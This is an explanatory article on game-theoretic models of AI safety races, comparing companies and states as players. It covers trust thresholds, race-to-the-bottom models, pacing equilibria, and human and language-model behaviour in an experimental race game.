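# Collective Action Problems in AI Development: Companies and States Compared

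## What a collective action problem is, and how companies and states can be players in one

A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. For example, factories that share a river might all prefer clean water, but if only one pays for filters, it has higher costs and the river is still dirty. In artificial intelligence (AI) development, the shared good is safety. Testing a system thoroughly, and holding it back if it fails, takes time and money. A developer with rivals close behind may skip some of that work to stay ahead. Its rivals may then do the same, leaving all of them with riskier systems than any of them wanted.

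Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analysed this problem for companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, when all three were at OpenAI, one of the competing developers. States can also be players. A government may help its own companies get ahead of foreign ones or run its own programme, and either way it faces other governments with the same options. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defines the risk from racing in the same way for AI developers and "state-like actors", which assumes that both kinds of player face the same problem.

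### Why most products are safe, and why AI might not be

Carmakers do not need a pact to fit working brakes. Few people would pay much for a car without them, as OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, points out. Askell and colleagues count this market pressure as one of three forces that normally keep products safe. Customers who can tell that a product is dangerous pay less for it or avoid it, and the maker's reputation suffers. Under liability law, courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes. Regulation sets a minimum safety standard, with penalties for companies that fall below it. Drug companies also profit from launching early, yet they do not abandon safety, most likely because these forces have together raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept.

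Each of these forces may be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how a neural network will behave by inspecting it, and waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor method if the first serious failure might be irreversible. Developers may not know how risky their own systems are, so an overconfident company can underinvest in safety without meaning to.

Liability works poorly for harms to outsiders, and even worse when those harms are diffuse. If AI-generated text erodes people's trust in what they read online, no single company is clearly to blame. A company also cannot pay out more than it has, so past that point a worse disaster costs it nothing extra, and it has little financial reason to guard against the worst ones. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and they move slowly. Companies can also relocate, which may lead countries to compete to offer the lightest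 rules.

Very fast progress would weaken all three at once. If one system put its owner the equivalent of many years ahead of everyone else, for example in tools for attacking computer networks, the owner could profit without first satisfying customers. A lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late. Askell and colleagues conclude that if progress were that fast, checks before release would matter more than penalties afterwards.

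Competition then makes matters worse through what they call, following earlier work on AI races, a race to the bottom. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish gains most. If one company cuts its safety testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and the others' places worsen, which gives them a reason to cut too. Once all have done so, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but their products are more dangerous. The cuts can go on until winning is barely worthwhile. A company might even release a system it considers worse than no system at all, because it expects a rival's to be worse still.

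All this depends on an advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be one. Latecomers can copy a leader's research and learn from its mistakes, which in some markets is worth more than a head start. Askell and colleagues describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. Companies have the same reason to hurry even if the race has no end point and they only want to stay ahead of each other year after year.

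### The game with two players

In this setting, a player cooperates by keeping its investment in safety at an acceptable level, and defects by letting it fall below that level to move faster. Two companies that cooperate can still compete fiercely over price, talent and performance.

Take two players who each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. The letters give the payoff to the player on the left.

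| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | a | b |
| **Player defects** | c | d |

Let p be the probability that the player assigns to the rival cooperating. Cooperating pays if its expected value is higher than that of defecting:

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Collecting terms gives p·(a − c) > (1 − p)·(d − b). On the left is what the player gains by matching a cooperative rival, weighted by the chance of having one. On the right is what it loses by cooperating with a rival that defects, weighted in the same way. When a is larger than c and d is larger than b, the condition becomes:

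p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

The fraction on the right is the trust threshold, the minimum probability of the other side cooperating that makes it worthwhile for a player to cooperate too. With illustrative payoffs of a = 8, b = 0, c = 6 and d = 3, the threshold is 3 / (2 + 3), or 0.6. A player will therefore cooperate if it thinks its rival is 70% likely to do so, but not if it thinks the chance is 50%. The table below shows how the threshold moves as one payoff changes at a time.

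| Change from the starting case | a | b | c | d | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Cooperating alone is much worse | 8 | −7 | 6 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Joint cooperation is worth more | 12 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Defecting alone gains less | 8 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Joint defection is worse | 8 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Defecting alone gains more | 8 | 0 | 9 | 3 | none |

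In the second row, both players rank the outcomes as before, with joint cooperation first. But the player's exposure, which is what it loses if it cooperates and the rival does not, is now so large that being 70% confident that the rival will cooperate is no longer enough reason to cooperate.

The model is crude, as Askell and colleagues admit. Real developers invest in safety to varying degrees, with no sharp line between cooperating and defecting. They can defect by accident, and they often cannot tell what a rival is doing.

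### Stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma

The first game-theory model to consider is the stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied to relations between states. If a group of hunters all keep to their posts, they catch a stag. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so the only reason to desert is fear that someone else will. Jervis ranks the outcomes for each hunter from best to worst: sharing the stag, being the only one to catch a rabbit, everyone catching rabbits, and staying at his post while another hunter deserts. Payoffs of 8, 6, 3 and 0 follow this order.

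The last row of the table is a prisoner's dilemma. A player gets 9 by defecting against a cooperative rival and only 8 by cooperating with it. The formula gives 1.5 as the minimum probability of the rival cooperating that would justify cooperation, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a player who is certain that the rival will cooperate does better to defect, so in a single round both defect and each gets 3 instead of the 8 they would get if both cooperated. More trust does not change this result. The players can avoid it only if the payoffs change or they play again.

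Repeating the game helps sustain cooperation because players can respond in later rounds to a defection today. Suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. A defector gains 1 in the first round (9 instead of 8) and loses 5 in every later round (3 instead of 8). With these numbers, a player does at least as well by cooperating as long as it values each round at least a sixth as much as the one before. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar effect in a more elaborate model of two AI firms, where the threat of racing later can keep both at a safe pace now. They suggest that the result might extend to the United States and China.

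Repetition helps only under certain conditions, however. Players must be able to recognise a defection in order to answer it, as Oye (1985) argued about states in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time. There must also be a next round, and Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a game played only once.

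Researchers disagree about which of the two games describes AI, especially for states. Abraham, Kavner and Moon titled their RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that such a race could bring war, loss of control over the AI or the ruin of a state's own political order, so a state that believed its rival would abstain would rather abstain too. The disagreement is over whether a is larger than c, that is, whether being the only one to race is worth more to a state than nobody racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues show in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that one model can produce either game, depending on how heavily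 states weigh a loss of control. The game may also differ from one choice to another. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues draw five factors from the inequality: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. Jervis, whom they do not cite, had listed the same five for states four decades earlier. The same logic therefore applies to both companies and states, though the size of each payoff and who can change it may differ.

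The more a player trusts its rival, the higher its p. Companies can raise a rival's trust by publishing what they invest in safety or by working on tests together. A government can do similar things, but Jervis observes that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a sincere promise may not last after the leaders who made it leave office.

The shared upside, *a*, is the value of joint cooperation. For companies, it includes fewer accidents and common standards that everyone understands. States may value the same gains less if they compare them with a rival's gains (relative gains). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, models a country's security payoff as its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so progress on both sides partly cancels out.

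Exposure is low when a player loses little by cooperating alone. OpenAI gives the example of lead-free solder, which manufacturers must use to sell electronics in the European Union, so a competitor who sticks with lead does the others no harm there. A company with high exposure may lose its market, whereas the most a state can lose, Jervis writes, is its sovereignty. Enmity, meaning how much worse a player finds a rival's safe victory than its own, increases exposure for both companies and states. But Jervis also thought states were harder to destroy than individuals, and he recalled that opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb believed America could survive a temporary Soviet lead. If so, a large state may be able to wait and see where a start-up could not.

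Low advantage means a low c. A company that makes non-standard USB connectors gains nothing, because its product fits few devices. But two nearly level front-runners have more to gain from a quick cut in safety. How much a state gains depends on whether a lead in AI converts into military or political power, which is far less certain than the lead itself.

The shared downside is the loss all players suffer if none cooperates. It might give states a stronger reason than companies to be careful, because a company can lose only what it owns, while a government that cares for its population has far more to lose in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms in their model counted losses to society as well as their own. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment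 (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) to a model of a race between states, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

A terrible shared downside can also discourage cooperation, though. If joint defection is worse than being exploited, and defecting alone is still the best outcome, the game becomes Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other to see who swerves. With a = 8, b = 0, c = 9 and d = −5, cooperating now pays only if p is *below* 0.83. A player who is sure that the rival will swerve does better to drive straight on, so trust in the rival makes the safe choice less attractive. Jervis describes how each side in such a game tries to convince the other that it will never back down.

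### Three roles for the state

The first open question on Askell and colleagues' list was how competition would change if governments led or supported AI development. A government that supports development acts as a facilitator, helping private developers under its jurisdiction with money, permits, light regulation or measures against foreign rivals. It influences their level of safety, but the companies still decide much of it. A government that leads development acts as a developer, owning or directing the programme and deciding the level of safety itself.

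The third role is outside enforcer, an authority above the players that can inspect them and punish defection. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, a regulator fines every company that defects, and the fine reduces its payoff by 4. Then c falls from 9 to 5 and d from 3 to −1, while a and b stay at 8 and 0. Each company now does better by cooperating whatever its rival does, so both cooperate and neither pays the fine.

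Companies have such an authority above them, at least within one country, but states do not. Jervis starts by observing that without an institution able to make and enforce international law, a policy that would reward everyone if all followed it can bring disaster to a state that follows it alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly observes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom in AI but has difficulty doing so beyond the sovereign state.

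The contrast is less clear when companies compete across borders. If the fine applies to one company but not to its foreign rival, the first cooperates, the second defects, and their payoffs are 0 and 9. The strict government has then left its own company with the worst possible payoff. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, raised much the same objection to one country halting work on superintelligence alone. Roussel and colleagues quote it as saying that such a halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". A government that starts as an enforcer is therefore constantly tempted to become a facilitator, helping its companies compete abroad by loosening the rules that held them to safety at home.

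De Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the usual remedies into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the players, and expects a mix to work better than any one alone. States have fewer of these remedies available because they have no government above them and no customers who could punish a careless state by buying elsewhere, so they depend heavily on what they can arrange among themselves. Jervis thought two arrangements useful where each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. The first is inspection, which gives early warning of a defection but cannot guarantee anyone's future intentions. The second is splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones, which lets each side check the other at every step and limits what it can lose at any of them.

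## Race models with companies as players

The two-by-two game leaves out how close the rivals are, which may determine how far a developer cuts safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the gap between rivals matters and each team can choose any level of safety. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford released the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The players in the model are "teams", which could be companies, government laboratories or any other AI developers.

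### A race with one winner

Each team starts with a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. For a company, enmity would depend largely on how much money it loses by coming second.

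Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that one leads by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − D, because it has to make up the gap by taking more risk. Winning that way is worth just under s − D to the follower. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower can expect s(1 − e). It therefore overtakes if:

s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e

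If the leader chooses more safety than D/e, the follower gains by cutting its own safety to overtake. The leader then has to cut its safety to get back in front, and the two keep cutting until the leader is down to D/e, where the follower no longer gains by overtaking. The leader has no reason to go lower, because it is already winning and further cuts would only add to its risk. If its lead D is at least as large as e, it can choose complete safety.

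With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Follower's expected value, whether it overtakes or holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leader's safety, with the same maximum of 1. The follower never builds the AI in these cases. The danger comes from how much risk the follower would take, because the leader has to stay ahead of a follower taking that much risk.

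More teams make this worse because the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). Each extra team therefore tends to leave the leader with a closer rival and less room for safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They think the last case is close to the real state of AI research, where organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If such a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, it raises its chance of winning by about x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But the cut also adds x to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

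The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is level with a rival can win the race by cutting safety slightly, whereas the same cut only slightly improves the odds of a team without that information. Whether full information is riskier than each team knowing only its own capability depends on the case. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks only if they are weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With full information, even strong teams take risks if their capabilities are close. But when enmity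 and μ are both low, full information is the safer of the two, as in the first row.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. With enmity at 0.5 and the importance of capability (μ) at 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

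A larger μ reduces the risk in every case, because skimping on safety then helps a team much less than skill does. If μ is close to 0, teams take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards methods that offer little reward for risk-taking, and encouraging teams to merge or share their discoveries.

All of this assumes a very simple race in which one team wins everything and only the winner can cause a disaster. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so no team can slow down for a while to see whether a rival does the same.

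### Slowing down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, appeared soon after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for pacing AI development. In its model, each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and the level they have reached is the safety threshold.

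There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face the same hazard, which is the rate per unit of time at which a disaster may strike and permanently end all profits. The hazard can grow as the leader gets further above the threshold, and the follower cannot reduce its own risk by being careful.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Each discounts future profits at rate r.

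Take two firms that start level at the threshold, each with profits of 1 per unit of time. If both pace themselves at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β), and the total discounted value is 1 / (r − g(α − β)). If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a constant hazard h reduces their expected value just as heavier discounting would. Racing is then worth 1 / (r − (α − β) + h). Comparing the two denominators, pacing is worth at least as much as racing when:

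h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

With g = 0.5, α − β = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.2 per unit of time, and at that hazard both courses are worth 3.33. For a hazard that grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

A hazard of 0.2 is high, since it means an 18% chance of disaster within one unit of time and an average wait of five units. At a hazard of 0.15, two firms with these payoffs would both still rather race than pace, even though they would face a 14% chance of ruin each year if the unit is a year. Both would be judging their own profits correctly, so trusting each other more would not change their choice.

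Even when both firms would prefer pacing, they may still race, because it costs more to slow down alone than together. A firm that drops from full speed to g gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival slows down too, it gets (1 − g)β of that back. This produces three regions:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone. Two firms that start level at the threshold will not keep pacing.
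- If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. As in a stag hunt, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing is not.

The table below uses the same figures, with α = 1 and β = 0.6.

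| Hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibria | Longest hidden lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 3.33 | racing | pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 3.33 | both | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.50 | 3.33 | both | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 3.33 | both | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.43 | 3.33 | pacing | any lag |

Pacing can require a leader to give up its lead. If the firms are not level, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader eventually slows down and waits. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader starts at the threshold with a small advantage. Waiting brings lasting safety if the rival will pace once it has drawn level. If the rival will keep racing, the leader races too, because slowing down earns it 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader never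 waits, because it would lose too much growth and face too much danger before safety research caught up.

Faster safety research reduces what a firm gives up by holding back. In the table's example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the first cutoff from 0.2 to 0.08 and the second from 0.5 to 0.2. However, when the hazard rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

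The model's weakest assumption is probably that both firms know where the threshold is and how fast the hazard rises above it, since real developers disagree about both. If one firm thinks the hazard is 0.1 and the other thinks it is 0.4, they disagree about whether pacing is worth having. The firms also cannot raise g by spending more on safety research, although real companies do some of that research themselves.

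### When it helps to know what a rival is doing

Companies use their newest systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, during which a firm's new capabilities stay hidden and bring neither profit nor danger. If the lag has length L, a firm that secretly races while its rival keeps to speed g gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival finds out. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot erase the lead. The longer the lag, the more a firm gains by breaking the arrangement.

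The last column of the table shows how long the lag can be before pacing fails. At a hazard of 0.3, two firms can keep pacing if each can hide its progress for no more than 1.2 units of time. At 0.4, the limit rises to 2.9 units because racing is more dangerous and the stolen lead is less likely to last. Above the upper cutoff, the lag no longer matters for pacing. With any lag above zero, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, whatever the hazard.

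This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that more information raises the risk, because the two models deal with different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are before they choose, and cut safety if the race is close. They choose only once, so they cannot react to what a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn how fast their rivals are moving and can respond, so a firm that expects a quick response has less to gain by racing.

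Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that questions of observability do not arise in the Armstrong model because it is static. In their own model, firms can stop but never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival already had. If firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

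Faster detection does not always help in that model, though. Suppose each firm has moderate trust in the other but suspects it may be the kind that never stops. If detection is slow, a firm loses a lot by waiting for proof, and it may do better to stop first and hope the other follows. With somewhat faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, and when both reason this way, stopping immediately is no longer an equilibrium. It becomes one again only when detection is faster still.

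Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having an evaluator such as METR, which tests advanced AI systems, work inside the company. If the evaluator publishes exactly how close two companies are, it may also create the pressure that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Confirming only that each company is keeping to an agreed pace would give rivals most of the information they need to respond, with less of that pressure.

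### People and language models in a race game

The firms in these models calculate their best strategy without error. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them up, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

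A player moved forward 1 step by choosing Safe and 1.5 by choosing Unsafe. Unsafe also earned more points per round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie.

Winners who had played Unsafe then risked a setback that would wipe out all their points. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment group. Losers always kept their points.

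For a race of exactly nine rounds, the rules imply these expected points:

| Maximum risk | Both always play Safe | Both always play Unsafe | One Unsafe round against a rival who always plays Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, players hardly face a dilemma, since two who always play Unsafe do slightly better than two who always play Safe. In the other groups, mutual Unsafe play is clearly worse for both. But a player can win the whole prize by playing Unsafe for a single round, at very little risk, and this is almost as tempting at a maximum risk of 90% as at 10%.

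Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. They had registered two main predictions in advance: that people would play Safe more often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk, which they measured beforehand, would predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither. They added the 10% group later, and its members did play Unsafe somewhat more than the others. (One of the paper's figure captions gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and the regression agree on this one.)

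The researchers had not planned the analyses behind their headline findings in advance. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. This may partly reflect some pairs being more reckless than others from the start. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect is smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

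The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is only just significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the regression omits each player's first choice. After a round in which only the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated association is reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations shows what caused a player's next move.

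Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game in August 2026 with language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, the human participants had played Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano played it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

Players with similar average rates of Unsafe play can behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was close to the human one, but its choices depended little on its opponent's previous move, which was the best predictor of people's choices. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. Behaviour varied much more from person to person than it did from race to race for most of the models.

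Such models may not understand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They did not compare this model's play with people's, so the test does not show how well the models they did compare understood the game. The prompt's wording also strongly affected play. Models played Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often when the prompt gave a company's executive the most risk-seeking attitude than when it gave the most cautious one. Among people, attitude to risk made almost no difference.

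In further races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano between 84% and 87%. Neither rate rose steadily. The points for each choice also changed with the number of players, so these runs cannot show whether more competitors alone make a race more dangerous.

Neither experiment is good evidence of how often real companies would cut safety. The participants were individuals in a short online session, with no colleagues, regulators or reputation to consider and no way to talk to their rival. More importantly, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game has no equivalent of the disaster that threatens both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The tendency to match a rival's behavior may carry over to companies. In the middle region, firms can keep pacing if each expects the other to respond to racing by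 racing, and many people seem to play that way.

### If the players were states

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might extend to the United States and China. This is plausible in one way, because their model has two players, whereas the industry has more. But the model also lets each player choose its own speed. A state that acts as developer can do this, but a facilitator can do so only if it can hold all its companies to an agreed pace.

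Unlike a state programme with no customers, companies can also face commercial pressure to prevent less serious harms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing businesses that use the same AI provider, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, although the provider may spend too little. The model excludes catastrophic risks, and the result depends on accidents costing a business money.

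If states care about relative gains, β is larger, because a rival's progress takes away more of the value of a state's own. The formulas suggest that this makes slowing down together worthwhile at lower hazards. If β rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while α stays at 1 and g at 0.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.2 to 0.05. When each side's progress nearly cancels out the other's, neither gains much from a race, so they lose little by slowing down together. The upper cutoff stays at 0.5, because a state that slows down alone loses as much as before. The middle region therefore grows, so the outcome depends on whether the two states trust each other over a wider range of hazards.

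Enmity is harder to fit into the pacing model, where a firm that falls behind still earns something, so losing the race is never worse than a disaster. A government might consider domination by a hostile power as bad as a disaster, which is an enmity of 1 in the Armstrong model, or even worse. Armstrong and colleagues leave enmities above 1 aside, but their reasoning extends to such cases when there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. At an enmity of 1, the follower is already willing to drop every precaution, so greater enmity cannot push the leader's safety below D. Such enmity would do more damage in the pacing model, because firms there slow down out of fear of a shared disaster, and a state that expected to lose anyway would have less to fear from one.

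Other parameters may favour states. A government may count a disaster as a greater loss than a company would. Patience also helps when the hazard grows during a race, and a state may plan further ahead than a company that needs to raise money next year, though elected leaders face deadlines too.

The harder condition for the United States and China to meet is that the leader must let its rival catch up. A company might accept this to avoid ruin, but a government that sees its lead as essential to national security may refuse, even if both countries would be better off according to the formula.

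Secrecy is another obstacle. Companies make money by releasing their systems, so rivals eventually learn what those systems can do. A state can use a system for intelligence or military purposes and keep it hidden for years. In the example above, with a hazard of 0.3, pacing fails once either side can hide its progress for more than 1.2 units of time. Evaluators could shorten that time, but only if both governments gave them access.

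## Race models with states as players

A company that loses a race can sell its assets, and its staff can find other jobs. A state can't wind itself up in this way, and no higher court can make a stronger state return what it takes. Theorists of international relations therefore assign states different payoffs from companies, but they disagree about whether two governments with those payoffs would ever hold back from racing.

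### Security and relative gains

Jervis's 1978 article centers on the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, even if it does not want to attack them. The others take similar steps in response, and all of them end up with more weapons and no more security. Companies rarely face this problem with each other, because governments protect them from attack.

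In Jervis's account, the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. States that want only security then arm against each other. If defence is easier and the difference is visible, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. It is uncertain whether advanced AI will favour attack, but its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. A system that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which of the two the system is doing.

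A state that fears for its security may also care how much its partners gain. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Grieco argued that states turn down profitable deals if the other side would gain more, because today's partner may use its new strength against them later. He wrote a state's utility as:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. A state's k is higher towards a rival than towards an ally. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* uses almost the same formula, in which a country's security is its own capability minus ψ (psi) times its opponent's. Dividing Grieco's utility by 1 + k gives that form, with ψ = k/(1 + k), so a k of 9 corresponds to a ψ of 0.9.

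Suppose that slowing down costs a country 10 units of capability. The formula gives these changes in its security:

| ψ | Both slow down | Only this country slows down | Only the rival slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −10 | +5 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −10 | +9 |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | +10 |

As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, caring more about relative position reduces the loss from an equal slowdown but not from a lone one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* considers only the lone slowdown and calls the contest a prisoner's dilemma, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires some benefit from safety. Without that benefit, at a ψ of 0.9, two countries that both slow down are still slightly worse off than if both had raced. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each country values the safety from a joint slowdown at more than 1 and the safety from slowing down alone at less than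 10.

Snidal replied to Grieco in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). He accepted that relative gains can block cooperation between two states, but showed that they matter much less when more states are involved. Two states that trade with each other get ahead of all those that don't, so even a state that cares only about its rank has a reason to make deals.

This is less reassuring for a slowdown, because countries that hold back together fall behind everyone else. If a country with a ψ of 0.9 divides that concern equally between two rivals, and only one of them slows down too, the country loses 5.5 instead of 1. A third country with a serious AI programme would therefore increase what the United States and China each lose by agreeing to slow down.

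Relative gains matter to companies as well as states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* applies the same coefficient, ψ, to competing AI companies. States differ from companies mainly in how high ψ is likely to be and in what they stand to lose.

### Why states might deploy at an expected loss

Two states may each release a system that they expect to harm them, according to Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, the first state to deploy artificial general intelligence ends the game. It becomes the leader and pays a cost I. With probability π, the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. Their expected payoffs are:

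Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

In a winner-take-all race (S = 0) with π = 0.8, I = 10, V = 50 and D = 200, the leader's expected payoff is −10 and the follower's is −40. Both lose, but the leader loses less, so each state prefers to deploy first. If D doubles to 400, the payoffs fall to −50 and −80, and leading is still better by 30. The harm from the catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them.

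Leading beats following whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which is 12.5 here. But the leader can expect to gain from deployment only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), or 62.5. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe, meaning a larger D, widens the region by raising only the upper limit. A lower π also widens it, and at a π of 0.5 the region runs from 20 to 220. More safety research would narrow the region by raising π, but a state that expects its rival to deploy first cannot count on having time for that research.

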